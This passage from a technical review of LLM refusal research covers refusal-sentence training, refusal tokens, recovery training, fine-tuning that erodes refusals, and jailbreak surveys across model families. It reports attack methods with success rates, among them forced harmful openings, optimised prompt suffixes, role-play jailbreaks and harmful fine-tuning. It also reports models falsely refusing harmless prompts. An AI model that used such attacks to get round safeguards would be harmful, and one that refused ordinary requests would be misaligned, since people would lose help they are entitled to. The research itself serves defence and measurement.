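|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence first, then reasons | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Refusal sentence in the middle | 58 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Refusal sentence last | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 |
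| Reasons only | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |

Moving the sentence from the start to the end raised compliance by 10 to 24 percentage points, and removing it raised compliance by 24 to 32 points.

Models trained without the refusal sentence were about as safe as those trained with it. On AdvBench, no version complied with more than 5% of the harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, removing the sentence raised compliance from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, and changed it by at most one percentage point for the other two models. When Kim and Kim repeated the grading with a different judge model, the 6% figures for Llama and Mistral fell to 2% and 0%, so the increases may be due to the choice of judge.

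The pattern also holds in models small enough for a phone. Removing the refusal sentence raised compliance with the XSTest prompts from 47% to 66% for Gemma-2-2B and from 47% to 72% for Qwen2.5-3B. On MaliciousInstruct, compliance rose from 5% to 10% for Gemma and from 2% to 7% for Qwen. Two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters showed a similar benefit with almost no increase in harmful compliance. Removing the sentence may therefore reduce safety more in small models, but a difference of five points between single training runs is weak evidence for that.

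The four main models were also tested on four sets of harmful and jailbreak prompts. The reasons-only versions complied with 13% to 20% of the prompts on average, one percentage point less in each case than the versions with the refusal sentence first. Mistral complied with 27% when its training data contained only refusal sentences, compared with 15% for the reasons-only version.

Kim and Kim's grading of harmless prompts probably exaggerates the benefit. Their judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any apology, disclaimer or ethical warning, even if it went on to help. In one example, the model apologises for not having a body to shoot a football goal with, then gives useful tips. A model that has learned to open with an apology will produce more answers like this, so the gap in outright refusals could be smaller than the gap in the table. Human reviewers agreed closely with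 the judge, at 74% compliance against its 71%, but they labelled only answers from the reasons-only version of Llama.

Cutting the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as a refusal sentence, still gave compliance rates of 69% to 74%, so length doesn't explain the result. The content of the reasons also matters. Reasons that named the requested action led to compliance with 72% to 83% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 60% to 69% for reasons that referred vaguely to "such a request".

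Adding more safety examples of the same kind increased false refusals. When Kim and Kim raised the number of examples from 256 to 2,048, Llama's compliance with harmless requests fell from 48% to 16% if the training responses contained just refusal sentences, but only from 71% to 70% if they contained just reasons. Qwen's compliance fell more than Llama's in the reasons-only version, from 65% to 54%.

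A fixed refusal opening doesn't have to cause this much over-refusal, since Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the same prompts. Meta's training data are not public, but *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* notes that the Llama 3 team built a special dataset of borderline prompts. The 256 safety examples in the experiment all used harmful requests, so they couldn't teach the models to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

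### What a uniform opening does to the first token

Kim and Kim also measured how certain the models were of their first token. They used entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

An entropy of H is equivalent to choosing among e^H equally likely tokens. On AdvBench, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 with the refusal sentence first and 1.11 with reasons only, or about one token and three tokens. The other three models changed in the same way. On ordinary requests the difference was small, with Llama averaging 0.62 and 0.76.

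The reasons-only Llama refused 98% of AdvBench requests, but its answers typically start with a statement about the requested act, so a measure based on "I" as the first token would miss most of these refusals.

An opening phrase can cause false refusals even if it doesn't express a refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only refusal in the training data. Compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts dropped from 71% to 44% for Llama and to between 51% and 55% for the others. They attribute this to the models learning to associate the phrase with refusing. For instance, after thanking the user for a question about a cracked pipe, a model advised calling a plumber instead of explaining the repair.

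Varying the wording helped less consistently. With 15 different refusal sentences in place of the originals, compliance rose from 39% to 55% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, but only from 37% to 43% for Qwen, and it stayed at 44% for Gemma. Unlike removing the sentence, varying the wording also reduced safety, raising compliance with AdvBench requests from 1% to 10% for Mistral and from 1% to 6% for Gemma.

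A last experiment used five versions of the training data, each with its own chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). A refusal began with the refusal sentence only if the request contained that word. About 51 of the 256 refusals in each version began with it, and the others gave only reasons. After training with "shoot" as the chosen word, Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on refusals that gave only reasons.

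Some of the individual drops amount to only three of the 50 questions per word, but the overall pattern is much stronger. In all 20 combinations of model and word, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the version that targeted that word. The models had learned to connect a word in the request with a stock opening, and they used that opening for harmless requests too.

### A special token for the decision

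If a uniform opening works as a label for refusals, a developer can also make the label explicit. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, did this by training Llama-3 8B to begin every refusal with a special refuse token and every other answer with a respond token. At the first step, the software then applies a simple rule:

$$\text{begin with the refuse token if } P(\text{refuse token}) > T$$

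The developer sets the threshold T and can change it without retraining. In an invented example, the refuse token has a probability of 0.9 for a harmful request and 0.3 for a harmless one that sounds alarming. With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses only the harmful request. At 0.2 it refuses both, and at 0.95 it refuses neither. Without a refuse token, the developer usually has to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model to get a different refusal rate.

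Jain and colleagues trained a model on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals of unsafe requests and of questions that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. They tested it on 1,000 prompts it should refuse and 379 it should answer. Lowering the threshold for the refuse token produced more correct refusals and more false ones, and raising it did the reverse. Giving each of the five refusal categories its own token let them adjust the categories separately.

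Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model must get better at distinguishing prompts it should refuse from those it should answer, so Jain and colleagues stress the value of contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. With about 1,000 of these in the training data, the model with special tokens had a better trade-off between correct and false refusals than a model trained without them.

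The refuse token is easier to interpret than "I", which can begin either kind of answer. But a model can still comply after producing the refuse token, so Jain and colleagues used a judge model to read the full answers. The method also makes the refusal decision even shallower by concentrating it in one token. Anyone who can force the opening of an answer can insert the respond token. The refuse token is therefore useful for adjusting how readily a model refuses ordinary users, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the decoding.

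### Training models to return to a refusal

Other researchers have tried to make refusal less dependent on the opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples, in which an answer starts with harmful text and abruptly switches to a refusal. They collected 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

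The first term trains the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens are in the context but not in the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answer y′ to a harmless instruction x′, which keeps its normal behaviour stable. The weight α was 0.2.

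The attack success rate fell in every test:

| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Worst answer over many decoding settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, so the training affected more than the opening. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because it uses ordinary requests, AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether the model refuses more harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

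*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* combines similar recovery examples with a second loss. At every position in a harmful answer, this loss trains the model to make "sorry" the next token:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \ln P(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

With the second loss, a 300-token harmful answer provides 300 opportunities to learn to stop, compared with one from a recovery example. This loss helped most against an attack that hides the request inside a programming task. On Llama-3-70B, that attack succeeded 86.0% of the time after ordinary safety training, 88.0% with recovery examples alone, 28.0% with the second loss alone and 21.5% with both.

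The combined method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model from 70.6% to 8.8%, but it raised the false refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought false refusals back down to 18.0%, with an ASR of 13.2%. The researchers tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, which resemble the added ones in style, so the improvement might be smaller on other harmless prompts. They also found large reductions in ASR for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but the false refusal figures are for the 70-billion-parameter model, and the rates could be different for small models.

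Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer, even after a long refusal. For each training example, they tried 32 random positions in the refusal, cut it off there and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They then scored each position by how much more likely the model was to continue the harmful text than to restart a refusal:

$$\Phi = H - R$$

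H is the average log-probability of the next tokens in the harmful answer, and R is the average log-probability of the most likely of four short refusals. Training used the position with the highest score, where the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer.

They compared this with further training on plain refusals and with training on recovery from harmful openings only. The table gives the ASR for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

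| Further training | Passage inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) | Passage at the start (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% / 85.8% | 75.3% / 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% / 34.3% | 3.8% / 20.9% |
| Recovery at any position | 2.7% / 5.9% | 6.5% / 21.2% |

Plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both attacks. This supports the argument that ordinary safety data lack examples of what to do after a harmful opening. The other two rows show that recovery works best in situations the training covered. Both recovery methods used 50-token passages, and with both, about a fifth of the attacks succeeded when the harmful opening was 100 tokens long.

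Training on recovery at any position also made the model more resistant to other attacks. On 200 requests from the HarmBench test set, the success rate of attacks that use optimised text in the prompt fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

### Moving the decision into a written assessment

Recovery training leaves the first decision at the start of the response and adds later chances to refuse. *ShallowDefend* instead postpones the decision until the model has written an assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm. The model then writes a decision to comply or refuse, followed by the reply. The system prompt sets this format, and reinforcement learning trains the model to choose correctly.

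The training conversations come from requests already labeled harmful or harmless. The reward is 1 if the model's stated decision in the final turn matches the label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply. The researchers argue that this is safe because the reply depends on the decision. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training.

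The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns. The table compares it with the original models and with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. XSB is another test of false refusal.

| Model and training | Safe under multi-turn attack | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
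| With supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| With assessment and reinforcement learning | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 59.9% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| With assessment and reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

For Qwen, the system prompt alone raised the share of safe answers to 71.8%, so the format accounts for about half of the safety gain. For Llama, the prompt raised the share only to 66.3%, and most of the gain came from training.

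For both models, false refusals at least doubled on XSTest and rose sharply on XSB, even though half of the training conversations were harmless. That half came from a collection of ordinary conversations, which may include few harmless requests that sound dangerous. If so, the remedy would be contrast examples, as with the other methods.

A version that based the reward on a judge model's verdict on the reply, and let the model redirect the user instead of refusing, had similar drawbacks on Llama. On Qwen, it was less safe (87.6%) but refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts (16.8%).

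The usual first-token measures are useless for this format, because every answer starts with the assessment's heading. An equivalent measure would compare the probabilities of "comply" and "refuse" at the decision, and would depend on the assessment the model had just written. The assessment also lengthens every reply, which would be a disadvantage on a phone.

### How further fine-tuning undoes refusal

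Developers and users often fine-tune chat models for their own purposes, which can quickly remove the models' refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Full training for 25 passes through the data raised it only slightly further, to 88.9%.

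They also measured the KL divergence of the retrained model from the original along the retrained model's answers. The divergence was by far the largest at the first few tokens. This is consistent with the large gradients there and means the tuning mainly replaced the refusal opening.

Harmless data can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised the ASR to about 25%, and fine-tuning on a database-query task raised it to about 15%. Most of the increase came in the first 10 of more than 600 steps, by which point the ASR was already 22.1% and 13.6%, respectively.

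Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch in how helpful answers begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open them with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or query. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few tokens, and the resulting weight changes may also disrupt the refusal openings.

Gemma-7B's chat version hardly changed on the same harmless tasks, and its ASR stayed below 3%. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma's refusals are more robust.

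### Constraining the first few tokens

If the damage is concentrated at the opening, restricting changes there should prevent most of it. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that multiplies the usual gradient at each position t by a weight. Let r be the probability of the training token under the current model divided by its probability under the original chat model. The weight can then be written as

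$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model makes the training token more likely than it originally was, r grows and the weight shrinks. The constant β sets how fast this happens. Qi and colleagues used a high value for the second to fifth tokens, a moderate one for the first and a low one for the rest:

| Position | β | Weight when the token is 10 times as likely | Weight when it is 1,000 times as likely |
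|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Sixth onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Training can therefore change the body of an answer while the opening stays close to the original. The learning rate started low and increased over the first 10 steps because the weights offer no protection until the model starts to change.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-7B chat, standard | Gemma-7B chat, constrained |
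|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

These are attack success rates after fine-tuning. The models learned the harmless tasks nearly as well with the constraint as without it. The largest loss was on maths, where the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

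Qi and colleagues also tested the method with the same β at every position. With the low β, harmful tuning again raised Llama's ASR to 86.2%. With the high β, the ASR was only 0.5%, but accuracy on the maths task fell to 2.1%. A moderate β of 0.5 came close to the main version on both measures, with an ASR of 7.2% and maths accuracy of 34.8%, so singling out the opening helps, but not by a large margin.

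The slow start turned out to matter a great deal. The table separates its effect from that of the constraint, using Llama's ASR:

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Slow start only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

For the summaries, the slow start provided nearly all of the protection, and the constraint alone provided none. This fits the idea that abrupt early updates cause the damage when fine-tuning on harmless data. A slow start alone did not help against harmful data, because those examples keep training the model away from the refusal opening throughout the run.

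Recovery training also gives some protection against later fine-tuning. After standard tuning on the same harmful examples, the Llama model's ASR was 55.2% with recovery training and 88.9% without it. After tuning on the summaries, the ASR was 2.1% with recovery training and 23.4% without it. Adding the constraint and slow start to the tuning on harmful examples reduced the ASR of the model with recovery training to 5.2%, no better than the original model's 4.6% with the same additions.

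Qi and colleagues propose the constraint for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on company servers, where the company controls the training objective. It can't protect an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone who downloads the weights can use the standard objective.

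## Surveys across model families and sizes

Training experiments cover only a few base models, while surveys test dozens of released chat models on the same harmful requests. The surveys show large differences between model families and no consistent effect of size.

### Which families refuse

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 63 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories, in eight ways: plainly, in jailbreak prompts written by people, in persuasive rewordings, and with extra prompt text optimised by each of five methods. All models ran with greedy decoding and their default system prompts, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

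Averaged over the eight tests, 30 of the 63 models had an attack success rate (ASR) above 40%. For 24 models, the plain question was enough to get a harmful answer more than half the time. These are some of the results:

| Family and sizes | ASR, plain questions (%) | ASR, average of eight tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 14.3 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B / 3B | 21.4 / 27.1 | 19.9 / 31.4 |
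| Gemma (first version), 2B / 7B | 14.3 / 27.1 | 35.2 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B / 1.5B / 3B / 7B | 12.9 / 8.6 / 14.3 / 25.7 | 36.1 / 28.6 / 31.9 / 38.9 |
| SmolLM2, 135M / 360M / 1.7B | 47.1 / 52.9 / 44.3 | 36.7 / 51.7 / 52.3 |
| H2O-Danube3, 500M / 4B | 62.9 / 48.6 | 55.6 / 52.2 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues count the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Qwen and MiniCPM families as fairly resistant, along with small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA, StableLM, SmolLM, H2O-Danube and Dolly are among the weakest. They report that the resistant group has an average ASR below 30% and an ASR close to zero on plain questions. In the individual results, however, 12 of the 13 Qwen models average more than 30%, and every model in the survey scores at least 8.6% on plain questions.

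Part of the reason is the choice of questions. In three categories (economic harm, government decisions and political lobbying), the ASR was close to 100% for every family. These categories make up 15 of the 70 questions, so they could raise a model's overall ASR by as much as 21 percentage points. Developers may never have meant their models to refuse some of these questions.

The researchers also tested a defence, a short reminder to behave responsibly. It lowered the success rate of the strongest attack by between 32% and 74% in the resistant families but changed it little in most of the weak ones. The reminder seems to work only if the model has already learned to refuse. In one case, Qwen-7B-Chat began with "Sure, I can help you with that" and then warned against the request, so a first-token measure would have misclassified its answer.

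A second survey, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* by Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), covers 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It uses five sets of harmful requests, some combined with one of 56 jailbreak techniques. The researchers also added text that imitates the start of cooperative reasoning, either at the end of the prompt or as a forced opening to the response. With thinking mode off, this text raised the average ASR by 5.0 percentage points in the prompt and by 41.4 points as a forced opening. Weakness at the opening is therefore common among recent models and not limited to Llama-2 and the first Gemma.

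The survey's overall ranking uses each model's highest ASR across these placements, so it mostly reflects resistance to forced openings and is a poor guide to how often a model refuses plain requests. The safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The least safe were the models distilled from R1, Mistral v0.3 and Seed-OSS. Newer models were not always safer, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, did better than openPangu-Embedded-7B, from September 2025.

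The R1-distilled models are in the resistant group of one survey and among the weakest families in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the second survey doesn't include families such as TinyLlama and Dolly, and it ranks models by their worst results.

### Readiness to refuse in released models

Kim and Kim tested the developers' own chat versions of the four models they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of requests each one complied with:

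| Released chat model | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 4 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 4 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 25 | 93 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 69 | 78 | 96 |

Mistral complied with most of the harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. Its base model can be trained to refuse such requests, since one of the versions Kim and Kim trained from it complied with only 1% of AdvBench prompts.

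The models that complied with more AdvBench requests also answered more of the harmless ones. Some of the difference between families therefore reflects a general readiness to refuse rather than better recognition of harm. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off across more than 120 models. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety but refused a third of harmless requests. Neither jailbreak survey measured false refusals, so a model could do well in them by refusing too much.

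Mistral's newer models refuse more often. In a test on 30 of the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, Ministral 3 8B, from December 2025, refused 77%, and two larger Mistral models from March and May 2026 refused 93% to 97%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Ministral's refusal rate runs from 59% to 89%.

The improvement disappeared when the prompt asked the model to answer as a fictional or historical character. On these prompts, every Mistral model tested scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, while the comparison models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, averaged about 0.04. A model family can therefore catch up with others in refusing plain requests without a similar gain in resistance to jailbreaks.

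### Size has no consistent effect

In the 63-model survey, whether larger models are safer depends on the family and the test. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 2-billion one on plain questions but better on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to plain questions three times as often as the 1.5-billion version, while the larger H2O-Danube3 was safer than the smaller one. With only 70 questions, an attack success rate of 14.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 24%, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

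Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models can be easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better. In the first SmolLM series, the ASR for human-written jailbreak prompts rose from 40.6% at 135 million parameters to 64.9% at 360 million and 71.7% at 1.7 billion. But these models also gave harmful answers to 49% to 71% of plain questions, so these results show more about the models' ability to answer than about how refusal changes with size.

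Li, Zhen and colleagues found no general correlation between size and safety either. They report that larger models were more vulnerable within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families, but less vulnerable within Gemma. The Gemma trend is based on two models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, both above the small range.

Their results for two Qwen3 models show how easily such an ordering can change. These are the ASRs on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreak versions, without the added reasoning text:

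| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, final answer only | Thinking on, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |

The larger model is slightly safer with thinking off and less safe with it on. The gap is widest in the last column, where a response is unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contains harmful content. A model may write something harmful in its reasoning and still refuse in its answer.

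In another comparison, larger Qwen and Llama models gave harmful answers less often, the opposite of the trend that Li, Zhen and colleagues report for Qwen. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, put 1,840 harmful prompts to several released chat models before fine-tuning them. A judge model rated 27.0% of Qwen3-4B's answers as harmful, compared with 6.8% of Qwen3-8B's. For Llama, the figures were 9.4% at 1 billion parameters and 5.1% at 8 billion.

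### Training choices that may weaken refusal

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, and they single out DPO, distillation and multilingual data. Their evidence for the first is a set of models with one version trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with DPO added:

| Model | Average ASR, SFT | Average ASR, with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 28.7% | 53.8% |
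| OLMo-7B | 38.9% | 53.9% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 53.5% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 55.0% | 63.5% |

The DPO versions often began with a refusal and then complied, which the researchers call "compliance drift". If this is common, first-token measures would make these models look safer than they are. The table is weaker evidence against DPO itself, since the survey doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the preference data. Pairs that reward helpfulness and include few harmful requests could weaken refusal, while pairs that mark refusals as the better response should strengthen it.

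The evidence that distillation makes models less safe is also incomplete. On plain questions, the R1-distilled Qwen models had an ASR of 27.1% at 1.5 billion parameters and 51.4% at 7 billion, compared with 8.6% and 25.7% for the Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes. Averaged over all eight tests, though, the distilled and chat models were nearly equal, at 26.7% and 28.6% for the 1.5-billion models and 40.6% and 38.9% for the 7-billion models.

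The Qwen2.5 chat models are also an imperfect baseline. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, rather than the ordinary chat model, so the comparison can't show that distillation removed a refusal habit.

Li, Zhen and colleagues also conclude that distilling reasoning from R1 generally weakens safety, but one of their small models is an exception. With thinking on and the strongest reasoning text at the end of the prompt, the ASR on SORRY-Bench was 16.1% for Qwen3-8B and 9.0% for its R1-distilled version. When the text was a forced opening instead, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.5% and 37.3%.

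*aiXamine* reports a much larger effect, a fall in robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 points after one kind of distillation. That score, which doesn't measure refusal, appears to come from classification tasks with slightly altered wording, such as judging whether a review is positive.

The argument about multilingual data is the weakest. Qwen1.5 supports more languages than the first Qwen series, and its average ASR was higher by 27 points at 1.8 billion parameters and 11 points at 7 billion. But Qwen2 is also multilingual, and its ASR at 7 billion parameters fell back to 32.0%, close to the first series' 31.1%.

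### What developers disclose

Explaining these differences would require knowing how each developer trained its models to refuse, but public accounts tend to describe the general training method in much more detail than the safety data.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral's recipe for its small models. Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14, then 8, then 3 billion parameters, and trained each smaller model to match the original's token probabilities. For supervised fine-tuning, it used the larger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher. In a final stage of online DPO, the model generated two answers to each prompt and a reward model estimated which people would prefer. The recipe mentions no separate safety stage and no refusal data. The small models may have learned to refuse from the teacher or the reward model, but the description isn't detailed enough to tell.

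Alibaba also relied on distillation for the small models in Qwen3, the series before Qwen3.5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba first trained the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on answers from larger Qwen3 models. In a second phase, the small models generated their own answers, and Alibaba trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. If the prompts included harmful requests, this second phase would have trained the small models directly on the teacher's probabilities for refusal openings.

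DeepSeek's R1 went through a reinforcement learning stage that used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned from about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compiled an overview of training data and methods for other model families. The Llama 3.2 entry lists pruning, distillation, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, but gives the training data as unknown. The entries for Gemma and Phi mainly cover architecture and the amount of pretraining text, and the entry for SmolLM2 names its pretraining datasets. None of these entries describes refusal data, although the developers' own documents may give more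 detail.

One reason Kim and Kim give for running their main experiments on base models is that the alignment data and training pipelines of the four released models they tested are proprietary and undisclosed. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are an exception because their training data is published. For most other families, a survey can't separate the effect of more refusal examples from that of better contrast examples, a safer teacher or a different reward model.

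### Refusal wording also varies

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how 16 models, most of them large, word their refusals of 200 harmful requests. A judge model labelled features such as apologies, reasons and offers of alternative help. Its labels for apologies matched those of human annotators in 75 of 77 sampled refusals.

Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. Across all the wording features, the two Qwen models differed by an average of 8.7 percentage points, whereas the 8B and 70B Llama-3.1 models differed by only 2.4. The smaller Llama model gave no reason in 77% of its refusals and the larger in 68%.

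The difference between the Qwen models affects any measure of refusal based on apology phrases. Suppose both models refuse 90% of a set of requests. A search for "I'm sorry" would give a refusal rate of at most 55% for the larger model and 13% for the smaller one. These are upper limits because the study counted apologies anywhere in a refusal, not just at the start.

A refusal set containing only the token "I" would avoid part of this problem. Researchers still need to check a set that works for one model size before using it on another, even when the tokenizer is the same.

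Refusal wording also changes over time. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, apologies fell from more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. If small models follow this trend, refusal lists built around "sorry" will become less reliable.

Refusals can also depend on the exact formatting of the prompt. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that tiny formatting changes made most open models far more likely to comply but had little effect on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

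### Why size comparisons mislead

An attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse and is also able to produce a harmful answer. If r is the refusal rate and q is the share of the other answers that a judge considers harmful, then

$$\text{ASR} = (1 - r)\,q$$

Suppose a small model refuses half of all harmful requests, but only 40% of its answers to the rest are coherent and detailed enough to count as harmful. Its ASR is 20%. If a larger model refuses 70% of the requests and 90% of its answers to the rest are harmful, its ASR is 27%, so it looks less safe even though it refuses more often.

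The 63-model survey contains likely examples of this confound. MobiLlama, at 0.5 billion parameters, had an ASR of 52.9% on plain questions but only 2.3% on human-written jailbreak prompts. The lower rate is unlikely to come from more refusals. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that several weak families comply with almost any harmful request, and suggest that complicated prompts distract these models from the question. Many of the weaker models' harmful answers were also repetitive and contained little usable detail.

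Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured compliance and harmfulness separately in models they had fine-tuned on general instructions. One judge decided whether an answer fulfilled the request and another whether it was harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, compliance generally rose over five passes through the training data while harmfulness fell, so the two measures would support opposite conclusions about safety. The measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers suspect that small models give more incoherent answers, which make the judges less reliable, but they did not test this directly.

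Incoherence can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The harmfulness judge flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% for the most accurate version.

Models of different sizes also tend to have different training histories. Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger teacher model, while Qwen3-32B was one of the teacher models. In the first Gemma release, the 2-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion. Llama 3.2's small models were made by pruning and distillation, and they belong to a different release from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

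Kim and Kim ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, training base models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on the same safety data. When the refusals in that data began with a refusal sentence, the models complied with 1% to 2% of AdvBench requests at every size. Given the same data, size made almost no difference to whether the models refused plain requests. Size could still affect how often jailbreaks succeed, or the probability of a harmful answer when a model refuses under greedy decoding.

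## Estimating the risk behind an observed refusal

Two models can both refuse a request under greedy decoding even if, with sampling, one would comply once in 1,000 answers and the other once in five. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero when scored on a single greedy answer. Several methods from 2026 replace this yes-or-no outcome with a probability, which helps researchers tell a firm refusal from a borderline one.

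### Adding up the harmful continuations

The total probability of all the answers to a prompt x that a judge J would label harmful is

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(x,y)=1} P(y \mid x)$$

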